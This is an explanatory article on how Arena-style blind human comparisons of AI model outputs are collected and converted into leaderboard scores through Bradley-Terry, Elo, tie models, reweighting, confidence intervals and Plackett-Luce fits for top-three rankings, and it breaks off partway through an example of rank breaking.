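# Arena-style human ranking of AI model outputs: how pairwise and top-three rankings are built, and what they can and cannot show

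## How a blind comparison of model outputs is run

Arena-style evaluation ranks artificial intelligence (AI) models by people's preferences. A person sends the same request, or prompt, to two models without knowing which models they are, and votes for the better output. The organiser combines votes from many people into a ranked list, or leaderboard. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which answer written prompts with text, but the method also works for images, video and web pages. The best-known example is a public website that opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

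### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

The older way to test a language model is to give it a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A program can mark the answers, so these tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are poorly suited to much of what people want from a chatbot. No key can list every good condolence letter or travel plan. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the platform's method, that a definitive right answer is hard or even impossible to establish for many complex tasks. Fixed questions can also end up in the text used to train new models once they circulate, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

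Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparison over grading each answer, say from one to ten, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better. With grades, one person might give a seven to an answer that another gives a five, and visitors to a website open to anyone cannot be trained to a common standard. However, paired comparison does not record how good the answers are, so a choice between two superb answers counts the same as a choice between two mediocre ones.

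Before 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were already having people choose between two model answers, largely to train the models further. Anthropic also converted these choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess. Each company ran its tests internally and could draw on few people. Anthropic's published data, for example, came from 143 users.

Chatbot Arena opened the procedure to the public. Its founders belonged to LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, that had recently built a chatbot called Vicuna. They had first used another model, GPT-4, to judge Vicuna's answers, but this gave them no practical way to keep rating new models as they appeared. In *Chatbot Arena*, the announcement that launched the site, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a system that could rank a new model after relatively few trials and put all models in a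 single order without testing every pair heavily. Voters could not see the models' names, which mattered from the start because the organisers had entered their own model. In the first week, visitors cast 4,700 usable votes on nine models, and Vicuna came first.

The platform's later name changes followed its growth. In *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), LMSYS gave the platform its own website to separate it from the collective's other work. LMArena then relaunched with a new interface and announced outside funding at the same time. By January 2026, the site was ranking image and video generators as well as language models, and it dropped the "LM" from its name to become Arena.

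### One battle from start to finish

A battle is one blind comparison, in which a visitor votes on outputs from two unnamed models for the same prompt. The visitor starts with an empty text box and can type anything. Chiang and colleagues supplied no questions because they wanted prompts as varied as those in real use. The platform then draws two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows the answers side by side under neutral labels such as A and B.

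If the visitor cannot choose between the first answers, they can write a follow-up. The same two models keep replying until the visitor votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). In the votes collected up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so the typical vote followed a single exchange.

The visitor can choose A is better, B is better, "tie", or "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a decisive vote. The other two options don't rank the pair, though they express different judgments of the answers. Arena provides no marking scheme, and its *How It Works* asks visitors only to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Voting is optional and unpaid, and Arena tells visitors there is no pressure to choose if they are unsure, so the votes come from people who had an opinion and chose to record it.

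The site reveals the names of the two models immediately after the vote. It also draws a new pair for the next reply, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

Suppose a woman asks for a short email declining a wedding invitation. Answer A is four warm sentences, and answer B is longer and suggests sending a gift. She votes for A. The platform has now recorded one person's choice between two particular outputs at one moment. The vote doesn't show how much better she found A, whether she liked its brevity or its tone, or whether she would choose it again next week. If she had asked about tax law, her vote would still show only her preference, and she might have preferred the wrong answer. Language models also commonly produce different text when given the same prompt twice, so a second pair of answers from the same two models could have reversed her choice. Any claim that one model is better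 than another comes from combining many such votes, under assumptions about how they fit together.

Other organisers also collect some indication of how strongly annotators prefer an output, which Arena's buttons don't record. In NVIDIA's arena for models that answer questions about driving videos, annotators can choose "prefer" or "strongly prefer" for either side, declare a tie, mark both outputs as bad, or skip the comparison.

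### Which votes count

Arena's rankings count only votes that people cast while the models' names are hidden. This rule has been in place since the first week, and Arena's *FAQ* still states it. A visitor who knows that an answer came from a famous laboratory may vote on the laboratory's reputation, or for a company they admire or work for, and an analyst could not tell such a vote from one based on the text. Visitors can keep chatting after the names are revealed, but any votes they cast then don't affect the leaderboard.

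For the same reason, Arena does not count most activity in the site's other modes. In "side by side" mode, visitors pick two models by name, and Arena keeps their votes for research but does not count them. In "direct" mode, visitors talk to one model they have chosen and normally do not vote. However, Arena converts some of these chats into blind battles, and it has counted the votes from those battles since May 2026.

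Even when labels are hidden, a chatbot may reveal its identity in its answer, so Chiang and colleagues discarded conversations that contained the names of models or companies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists later changes to the data cleaning. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and in October it removed the rare battles in which a model was compared with itself through two different connections. A rebuilt data pipeline in January 2026 applied the identity filter more consistently and extended the removal of duplicate votes to images and video. Searching for names cannot detect when a regular visitor recognises a model by its writing style.

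### Which models appear, and how often

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model must be publicly available before it can hold a regular place on the leaderboard. A model qualifies if the public can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), access it through a programming interface, or use it through a service such as a chatbot app. A model can also debut on Arena if its developer publicly commits to a general release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical.

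Arena then collects votes until the model's rating stabilises. It requires at least 1,000 votes and usually collects more. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or end the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

Unreleased models enter battles under codenames, and Arena reports the results privately to the developer, who may withdraw a model before the test is complete. If the developer later releases the model, Arena can list the score it earned under the codename but marks it "preliminary" until enough new votes have arrived since the release. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough. Arena introduced the mark in September 2025, explaining that scores may shift as prompts and votes change after launch.

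The method for choosing which models to pair has changed several times. At the launch in 2023, the organisers matched models they expected to be close in strength, then switched to uniform sampling, which gives every model the same chance of selection, to get better coverage. By early 2024 they were again concentrating votes on closely matched pairs, where the outcome was least certain. Chiang and colleagues tested a more refined version of this idea, an adaptive method, in a simulation built on 213,576 past votes. To estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, random draws needed 6,800 votes and the adaptive method needed 4,400. The difference was much smaller for overall scores, where random draws needed 17,200 votes and the adaptive method needed 16,400.

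Under Arena's current policy, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The policy gives no examples of these adjustments, but an earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, lists more frequent draws for new and leading public models. Uneven draws need not favour any model in the final scores, because the calculation gives more weight to votes from rarely drawn pairs.

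Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Up to 80% of battles can therefore involve a model that the public cannot yet use.

### Formats and scale

The procedure has spread well beyond chat. In late November, Arena (2026) listed separate leaderboards for text, answers that draw on web search, questions about pictures, questions about documents, web development, making and editing images, and making and editing video. Arena also has a group for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. It ranks them partly on preference votes and partly on what happens during the task.

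The people who vote can differ between formats. Arena's video battles began on the chat service Discord, where other community members could see a prompt and its two videos and vote on them. Since the battles moved to the main website, only the person who wrote the prompt may vote.

Text has the most votes of the formats with recent totals. Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models on 22 November. For image generation, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had 3,846,390 votes on 37 models in mid-December 2025. By the end of November 2026 it had 88 models, and 953,510 votes on prompts in the "art" category alone. The newer formats have far fewer votes. Arena's search leaderboard had 183,043 votes on 19 models on 29 January 2026, its leaderboard for turning still images into video had 396,333 on 33 models on 10 February, and its web development leaderboard had 391,241 on 90 models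 on 19 June. Each vote involves two models, so a web development model had appeared in fewer than 9,000 votes on average, compared with about 43,000 for a text model.

The 427 text models form 90,951 possible pairs, so 9.2 million votes spread evenly would give each pair only about 100. The actual spread is very uneven, partly because Arena retires old models from battles. The leaderboard puts all the models on one scale, even though a model retired in 2023 has never been compared directly with one added in 2026.

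Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, reported in a mid-2026 letter, *$100M in eight months*, that the platform had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations in total, with over 10 million visitors a month. The conversations include direct chats, which offer no vote, so the ratio of about one vote to nine conversations doesn't show how often people vote when they can.

### Other ways of asking

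The simplest task for a rater is to choose between two outputs. With more than two, the organiser can ask the rater to pick the best, rank the top three, or rank them all. A top-three ranking is an example of a top-k ranking, in which the rater orders the best k outputs and leaves the rest unordered.

The difference lies in how many pairs a single response puts in order. Five outputs form ten pairs.

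| Way of asking | Pairs that one response puts in order |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two | 1 of 1 |
| Pick the best of five | 4 of 10 |
| Rank the top three of five | 9 of 10 |
| Rank all five | 10 of 10 |

A top-three ranking of five outputs is nearly complete, since it leaves out only the order of the bottom two. With ten outputs, it gives the order of 24 of the 45 possible pairs. This is more information than a single pairwise comparison provides, but the rater has to read more and keep several outputs in mind at once.

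An organiser can also build a full ranking from two-way choices. Design Arena, another public site where visitors vote on the work of AI models, sends each prompt to four models and takes the visitor through a tournament of five battles. A meets B, and C meets D. Then the two winners meet, and the two losers meet. Suppose A and C win their first battles, A then beats C, and B beats D. A is first, D is last, and a fifth battle between B and C decides the middle places. The visitor has judged five of the six possible pairs, but has not compared A with D. The ranking places A above D on the assumption that a person who prefers A to B, and B to D, would also prefer A to D.

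## From pairwise votes to a score

Each vote compares two outputs, and most pairs of models on a large leaderboard have never been compared directly. To rank all the models, an organiser needs a rule for combining the votes. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model in 1929 for scoring tournaments. Bradley-Terry gives each AI model one number, its strength, and calculates the win rate for any pair of models from their strengths.

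### One strength for each model

Let model A have strength a and model B strength b, both above zero. The Bradley-Terry model sets A's chance of winning a decisive vote equal to A's share of the two strengths together:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A wins 60% of the time. Strengths of 30 and 20 give the same 60%, because only the ratio a/b matters. That ratio is the odds that A beats B, here 1.5 to 1.

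The Bradley-Terry model can predict the result between two AI models that nobody has compared, because it multiplies odds along a chain of opponents. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 decisive votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each winner is then 1.5 times as strong as its opponent, so A is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as strong as C. The predicted share of decisive votes for A over C is 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

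A leaderboard relies heavily on such chains. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed Chatbot Arena's votes up to September 2024, which covered 129 models. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had ever been compared directly. For the other 58%, any predicted win rate comes entirely from comparisons with other models. If no model in one group had ever been compared with any model in another, no chain would connect the two groups, and no number of votes within them could place them on a common scale.

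The Plackett-Luce model extends the same rule to rankings of three or more outputs.

### The Elo scale

Ratios of strength are awkward to read, so Arena converts them to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. A model's score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. If A's score is d points above B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 70.4 points. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding points, so in the example A is about 141 points above C. Putting 141 into the formula gives 69% again.

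| Lead in points | Predicted share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The constant has no effect on any prediction. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000 as purely cosmetic, a way to put the numbers in the range familiar from chess. A score of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself, and adding 200 points to every model's score would leave the ranking and the gaps between models unchanged.

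### Fitting the strengths to the votes

Real votes rarely match any set of strengths exactly. Suppose 100 people compare A and C directly, and A wins 70 times, one more than the 69 predicted. No single set of scores now fits all three results exactly, so the organiser has to choose which set to use.

The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any proposed strengths, the formula assigns a probability to each recorded vote. Multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood:

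likelihood = the product, over all decisive votes, of w / (w + l)

Here w is the winner's strength and l is the loser's. The computer searches for the strengths that make this product as large as possible. A product of a million fractions is too small for a computer to store, so the software adds their logarithms, which has its maximum at the same strengths. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, gives the derivation step by step. If r stands for the natural logarithm of a strength, each vote contributes

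log( 1 / (1 + e^(-(r(winner) - r(loser)))) )

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. For arena votes, the table of inputs has one row per battle and one column per AI model. In each row, the model on the left gets +1, the model on the right gets -1, and every other model gets 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The fitted coefficients are the log-strengths, so any statistics package that can run logistic regression can produce a leaderboard.

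At the best fit, each model's predicted wins add up to the number it actually won. In the example, A won 60 of its battles against B and 70 against C, 130 in all. The fitted scores put A about 145 points above C, with B halfway between. They predict that A will win 60.3% of votes against B and 69.7% against C, which also gives 130 wins. Adding the direct comparison between A and C changed the gap between them by only four points. The small mismatch is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because chance alone typically moves a win rate based on 100 votes by four or five percentage points.

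The basic fit uses only the two models and the outcome from each battle, not the prompt, the voter or the date. Clayton found that about 1.7 million votes contained 22,000 distinct combinations of models and outcome, so each combination could be stored once with a count. This and other changes cut the time for 100 repetitions of the fit from 19 minutes to 8 seconds.

LMArena says it now produces all its leaderboards with its open-source package, *Arena-Rank*. Anyone can install the package and fit a ranking to the votes the company has released. Because those are only a fraction of the total, outsiders can check the method on real data but cannot recalculate the official scores.

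### Why Chatbot Arena stopped updating scores vote by vote

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 with Elo, the method chess federations use, which updates both players' ratings after every game. The winner's rating rises by K × (result - predicted result), and the loser's falls by the same amount. The result is 1 for a win, and the organiser chooses K.

Suppose two models start at 1,000 and K is 32. A wins the first battle, in which the formula gave it a 50% chance, so A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B wins the second. Because A's predicted chance of winning had risen to 55%, A loses slightly more than it gained, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. Each model has beaten the other once, but the later winner has the higher rating. A larger K increases this advantage, while a smaller K means a new model takes longer to reach an accurate rating.

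Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, because they improve and decline over time. In December 2023, LMSYS gave two reasons why AI models are different. Most models do not change after release, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. LMSYS also had the complete record of battles in one place, whereas the chess system has to work for players scattered around the world.

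The organisers had already tried to remove the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings each time. The resulting scores were stable, but the spread across shuffles, which they used as the margin of error, was too wide. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once gave nearly the same ranking, so its main benefit was more precise margins, which were properly wider for new models with few votes.

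An Elo update is one small step of the same logistic regression, taken on a single battle. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a score updated this way never settles on a fixed value, which is useful when the thing it measures keeps changing but a drawback when it doesn't.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties, yet ties made up 20.4% of the 1.37 million votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed. The simplest treatment, which Chatbot Arena adopted in 2023, counts a tie as half a win for each side, so its outcome in the regression is 0.5. Clayton's version of the code gives 0.5 to every vote that did not choose a side, so "both are bad" has the same effect as "tie".

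Counting a tie as half a win for each model narrows the gap between their scores. Suppose model A gets 48 votes, model B gets 32, and 20 people declare a tie. If the ties are ignored, A has 60% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. If each model gets half of the ties, A has 58% and its lead shrinks to 56 points.

Two versions of Arena's text leaderboard from mid-November 2026 show a similar change in practice. First and tenth place were 29 points apart in the version that included tied votes, and 36 points apart in the version that excluded them, which used about a quarter fewer votes. The first eight places were the same in both, but a different model was ninth.

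When ties count as half-wins, the formula predicts a model's wins plus half its ties, as a share of all votes. The model's share of the votes that aren't ties is slightly further from 50%. The difference is less than one percentage point for score gaps of 10 or 20 points, but it can be three or more for a 100-point gap.

Statisticians have also built ties into the formula. Rao and Kupper's 1967 method assumes that a judge cannot tell two competitors apart when the difference between them is below some threshold. With a tie parameter v of at least 1, the chance that A wins is a / (a + vb), the chance that B wins is b / (va + b), and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Davidson's 1970 version adds a third term, v times the square root of ab, to the total a + b, and the chance of a tie is that term divided by the new total. For two equal models, v = 1.5 in the first method and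 v = 0.5 in the second both produce 40% wins, 40% losses and 20% ties. In both methods, ties become rarer as the gap between the models grows. Davidson's version also keeps A's odds of winning a decisive vote at exactly a/b, as in the original model.

Ameli and colleagues found that using a single tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots fitted Chatbot Arena's votes badly, with errors above 10% on the ties. They cut those errors by two orders of magnitude by letting the parameter vary by pair, with each chatbot contributing to its value. The better fit had much less effect on the chatbots' ranking. Across the 12 statistical models whose rankings they compared in detail, the leading chatbots kept stable places, and most of the movement was lower down. A ranking can evidently be about right even when its formula predicts ties poorly or not at all.

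### Correcting for uneven draws

Arena's voters compare some pairs of models far more often than others. If the Bradley-Terry formula described every pair exactly, this would affect only how precisely Arena could estimate the scores. If the formula is only an approximation, the scores themselves also depend on how often each pair was compared.

Suppose A still beats B 60% of the time and B still beats C 60% of the time, but A now beats C in 80% of their battles instead of 70%. No single set of strengths can reproduce all three results. If each pair has 100 votes, the best fit puts A about 200 points above C. If A and C have only 10 votes while the other pairs still have 100, their result counts for less and the gap falls to about 154 points, even though people's preferences are the same.

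Chatbot Arena addresses this by weighting votes. Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability of drawing that pair, so that the result would approximate one from sampling all pairs equally. In the example, each of the 10 votes between A and C would count ten times, and the gap would return to 200 points. Arena introduced an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025, according to its changelog.

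Reweighting makes scores noisier because a few heavily weighted votes have a large influence on them. Arena's confidence intervals widened after the change, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model.

Reweighting can raise the influence of a rarely compared pair, but it cannot supply votes for a pair that had no chance of being compared, such as a retired model and one released later. For those pairs, the score depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. Arena's claim in its April 2026 policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the platform sets the sampling probabilities is therefore too strong.

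### Confidence intervals

If different visitors had come to the site that month, the scores would have been slightly different. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range around each score. The method used to calculate the range should capture the true score 95 times out of 100.

Until July 2025, Arena used the bootstrap to calculate the interval around each model's score. This method randomly draws an equally large set of votes from the real ones, so that some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the scores again and repeats the process many times. A model's interval is the middle 95% of its scores across these repetitions.

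Arena now uses a formula that gives nearly identical intervals from a single fit. It calculates a variance for each score, and the interval extends 1.96 times the square root of that variance on either side. In LMArena's sample run of Arena-Rank, on votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root is 3.29, so the interval extends 6.46 points either way, from 1,117.61 to 1,130.53. An earlier preview of the same model had a variance of 65.67 and an interval of about 16 points either way.

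Textbook variance formulas assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Chiang and colleagues used a "sandwich" formula, which places a measure of the votes' actual scatter between two copies of a term from the textbook version. Its intervals remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but they are then intervals for the best-fitting scores, which may still misstate how often one model in a particular pair beats the other.

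To test the intervals, Chiang and colleagues simulated votes from a set of made-up true scores and found that the intervals contained those scores at about the intended rate. Because the simulated votes were independent and came from the Bradley-Terry model, the test confirms the arithmetic but cannot show whether real votes meet those assumptions.

Each interval also applies to only one model's score. If all 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard have separate 95% intervals, about 21 of the true scores should lie outside their intervals. Chiang and colleagues noted that ranks strictly require wider intervals that are all correct together, because a model's rank depends on every model's score. They reported both kinds. Arena-Rank's sample output gives the narrower, separate kind.

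All these ranges measure only sampling error. They do not reflect biased voters or unusual prompts, and they do not directly show how easily removing a few particular votes could change the top ranks.

### Adding answer length and other features

The regression can include more than the two models' identities. If visitors tend to prefer longer answers and one model usually writes more than its rivals, its score will reflect both the length of its answers and whatever else people like about them. Style control tries to separate the two by giving length its own coefficient.

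Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term to the difference in log-strengths:

r(left) - r(right) + g × z

Here z is the length of the left-hand answer minus that of the right-hand answer, divided by their combined length, and g is the effect of length. The regression estimates g and the models' strengths together from the votes. Twenty extra tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text, give a z of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. Li and colleagues treat the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists in the same way, each with its own coefficient.

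The regression can estimate g because the same two models meet on many prompts, and the difference in length between their answers varies. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer relative to its opponent's, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

A model that beats another 60% of the time leads it by 70 points. If its answers are always three times as long, z is 0.5. If the length coefficient estimated across all battles is 100 points on the Elo scale, length accounts for 50 of the 70 points, leaving a style-controlled lead of 20. The controlled score estimates how the two models would compare if their answers were equally long.

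That estimate depends on what else varies with length. Li and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could raise both length and quality, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem is often better than a bare answer. The regression may then deduct points that a model earned for a good explanation. Li and colleagues accept that their analysis is observational, and they proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly. The method also subtracts an average effect, using the same coefficient for every visitor and every kind of prompt, although people who want a quick fact may feel very differently about length from people who want an essay. In August 2025 Arena left style control off by default on its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

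The regression can account for other biases in the same way. When Arena began counting votes from battles within direct chats in May 2026, it added two features to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. One accounts for a tendency in those battles to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

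### From scores to ranks

Until late 2025, Arena's rank column allowed ties. Under the rule Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole intervals lie above its own. This favours models with few votes, because their intervals are wide and a rival's interval is less likely to lie entirely above them.

In November 2025 Arena replaced the shared ranks with two separate figures. The raw rank is simply the model's position in order of score. The rank spread gives the best and worst rank that the model could have, given every model's confidence interval:

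- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Three invented models show how it works.

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1510 ± 4 | 1506 to 1514 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Y | 1504 ± 5 | 1499 to 1509 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
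| Z | 1498 ± 3 | 1495 to 1501 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Y's interval overlaps both of the others, so Y could be anywhere from first to third. Z could overtake Y but not X, so its best rank is second. Arena's published formula for the worst rank omits the word "other", so taken literally it would count each model as its own rival and put Z fourth out of three. Arena's leaderboard evidently doesn't do this. In mid-November 2026, the leading text model scored 1526 ± 10, only two other models had intervals reaching above its lower limit, and its listed spread was 1 to 3.

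Arena also describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the example, the spreads of X and Z both include second place, so the two count as tied even though X's entire interval is above Z's. Scores and intervals are therefore a safer way to compare two particular models.

Two models can be distinguishable even when their score intervals overlap. If each score has a margin of 5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a margin of about 7, because the errors partly cancel. A gap of 8 points would then be larger than chance would readily explain, even though the intervals overlap.

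### Reading a leaderboard from 2026

The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's results. The issue for the week ending 6 September listed these ten text models at the top. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
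| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 |

Claude Fable 5, in first place, is 15 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.1, in tenth, so the formula predicts that it would win about 52% of decisive votes between them. It would take roughly 2,000 direct votes to tell such a small advantage from an even match with reasonable confidence.

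Arena can still detect the difference, because the scores also draw on tens of thousands of battles against other models. The lower end of the first model's interval is 1,502 and the upper end of the tenth's is 1,497, so the two don't overlap. With enough votes, a leaderboard can show that one model is ahead even when few users would notice the difference.

Many places in the top ten are unsettled. First and second are two points apart, with a margin of error of about 6 points on that gap. Claude Fable 5.1 had just joined with 2,906 votes, and its interval overlaps those of all nine others, so its true place could be anywhere from first to at least tenth. Tenth place had 1,492 points and twenty-second had 1,480, so a model in tenth place that lost just 12 points could drop a dozen places.

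By 22 November, new models had taken the lead on Arena's text leaderboard, and the gap between first and tenth place had grown to 26 points. With that gap, the first-place model would still be expected to win only about 54% of decisive votes against the tenth. IT之家 reported that the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another.

Scores on other leaderboards are more spread out. In the same September week, the top model for web development, GPT-6 Astra, had 1,797 points and the tenth had 1,625. That 172-point gap implies the top model would beat the tenth about 73% of the time. The web development and text scores come from separate fits to separate votes, so a score of 1,797 for web development does not indicate a better model than a score of 1,507 for text.

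### What the fit takes for granted

The calculation gives every model a score even when the votes don't meet its assumptions. The scores can be taken at face value only if models differ along a single dimension and don't change over time, votes are independent, and the mix of prompts and voters is stable.

The Bradley-Terry model is one-dimensional, meaning that it predicts every pairing from a single number for each AI model. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's predicted win rate against C must be at least as high as either of those rates. The model therefore cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It will still put the three in some order or score them as equal.

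The requirement that models stay the same applies to everything behind a name on the leaderboard. A company can change a model that runs on its own servers without telling anyone, and votes on the old and new versions then merge into one score. LMSYS saw how much this could matter in December 2023, when it separated two versions of GPT-4. The March version scored 1,201 and its June replacement 1,152. Visitors may really have preferred the March version, but LMSYS could not rule out that the voters had changed after June, or that the March version had benefited from never facing the newest opponents. To check, LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and after 1,000 new votes its results were still strong.

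Independence means that each vote adds new information. Chatbot Arena's first 243,329 conversations came from 90,051 users, fewer than three each on average, but some people voted 50 times or more. An organiser learns less about the public from 50 votes by one person who strongly dislikes bullet points than from one vote each by 50 people. The basic calculation treats the two cases alike, which would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

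The mix of prompts matters because models have different strengths. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. These percentages are rough because there were so few prompts, but they would correspond to Elo leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. An overall score averages over whatever visitors ask, so a change in their prompts can shift it even if the models stay the same. Battles within direct chats, for instance, contain longer and harder prompts and more coding than ordinary battles.

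## From top-three and full rankings to a score

A person who ranks several outputs gives the organiser several comparisons at once. The organiser can fit a statistical model to whole rankings, or split each ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. Splitting is simpler, but some ways of doing it give wrong scores, and even correct ways can make the scores look more precise than they are.

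### What a top-three ranking contains

In a top-three ranking of K outputs, the first choice beats K - 1 others, the second beats K - 2 and the third beats K - 3. This orders 3K - 6 of the K(K - 1)/2 pairs. With four outputs, it covers all 6 pairs, because the one remaining output must be last. With six outputs, it covers 12 of 15 pairs and leaves out the three among the unranked outputs.

A top-three ranking does not show how the rater would order the remaining outputs. The organiser should exclude pairs of these outputs rather than count them as ties, because a rater who stops after third place may still think the fourth output much better than the sixth. Entering the pairs as half-wins, as Arena does with ties, would move the scores of weaker models closer together without any evidence that the models are alike.

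Top-three rankings also measure strong models better than weak ones, because weak outputs rarely reach the top three. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, simulated rankings of 1,024 items. The errors were much larger for weak items when each simulated person ranked only their top choices, but about the same for all items when the ranked positions were scattered at random through the list.

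### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best output, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, an output's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the outputs still available.

Suppose outputs A, B, C and D come from models with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1. The order A, B, C, D requires three choices.

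| Choice | Total strength available | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A from A, B, C and D | 8 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| B from B, C and D | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| C from C and D | 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The probability of the whole order is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has probability 1/8 × 1/7 × 2/6, or about 0.006.

The probability of a top-three ranking from a larger set is also a product of three factors, and the total strength in each denominator includes the unranked outputs. If E and F join the set with strength 1 each, the chance that a rater ranks A first, B second and C third is 4/10 × 2/6 × 1/4, or about 0.033. The unranked outputs affect the fit because the rater passed over each of them three times.

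The organiser finds the strengths by maximum likelihood, as with pairwise votes, but multiplies the probabilities of whole rankings. With two outputs, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. The strengths mean the same thing in larger sets. A has a 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, chance of finishing above B, whether the rater sees two outputs or ten. An organiser can therefore combine pairwise votes, top-three rankings and full rankings in a single fit.

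This convenience depends on an assumption called Luce's choice axiom. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) describes it as the rule that other options do not affect the choice of one object over another. If people pick A twice as often as B when they see only those two, they should still do so when C and D are present.

The Plackett-Luce model can equivalently be described in terms of noise. Each time an output is judged, its appeal is the logarithm of its model's strength plus a random amount, and the rater sorts the outputs by appeal. The random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side. Replacing this curve with the normal bell curve gives a different ranking model, and so does flipping it left to right. The flipped version describes a rater who works from the bottom, discarding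 the worst output each time. An organiser who asks for the worst output first may therefore need to fit a different ranking model from one who asks for the best first.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank breaking splits a ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies. The order A, B, C, D becomes six results, from A over B to C over D, and the organiser fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots from an AI judge's rankings, says that rank breaking keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

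An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. Whether rank breaking gives consistent estimates of the models' strengths depends on which pairs the organiser keeps. Suppose models A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and raters rank their outputs exactly as the Plackett-Luce model predicts. A should then beat C in 80% of their comparisons.

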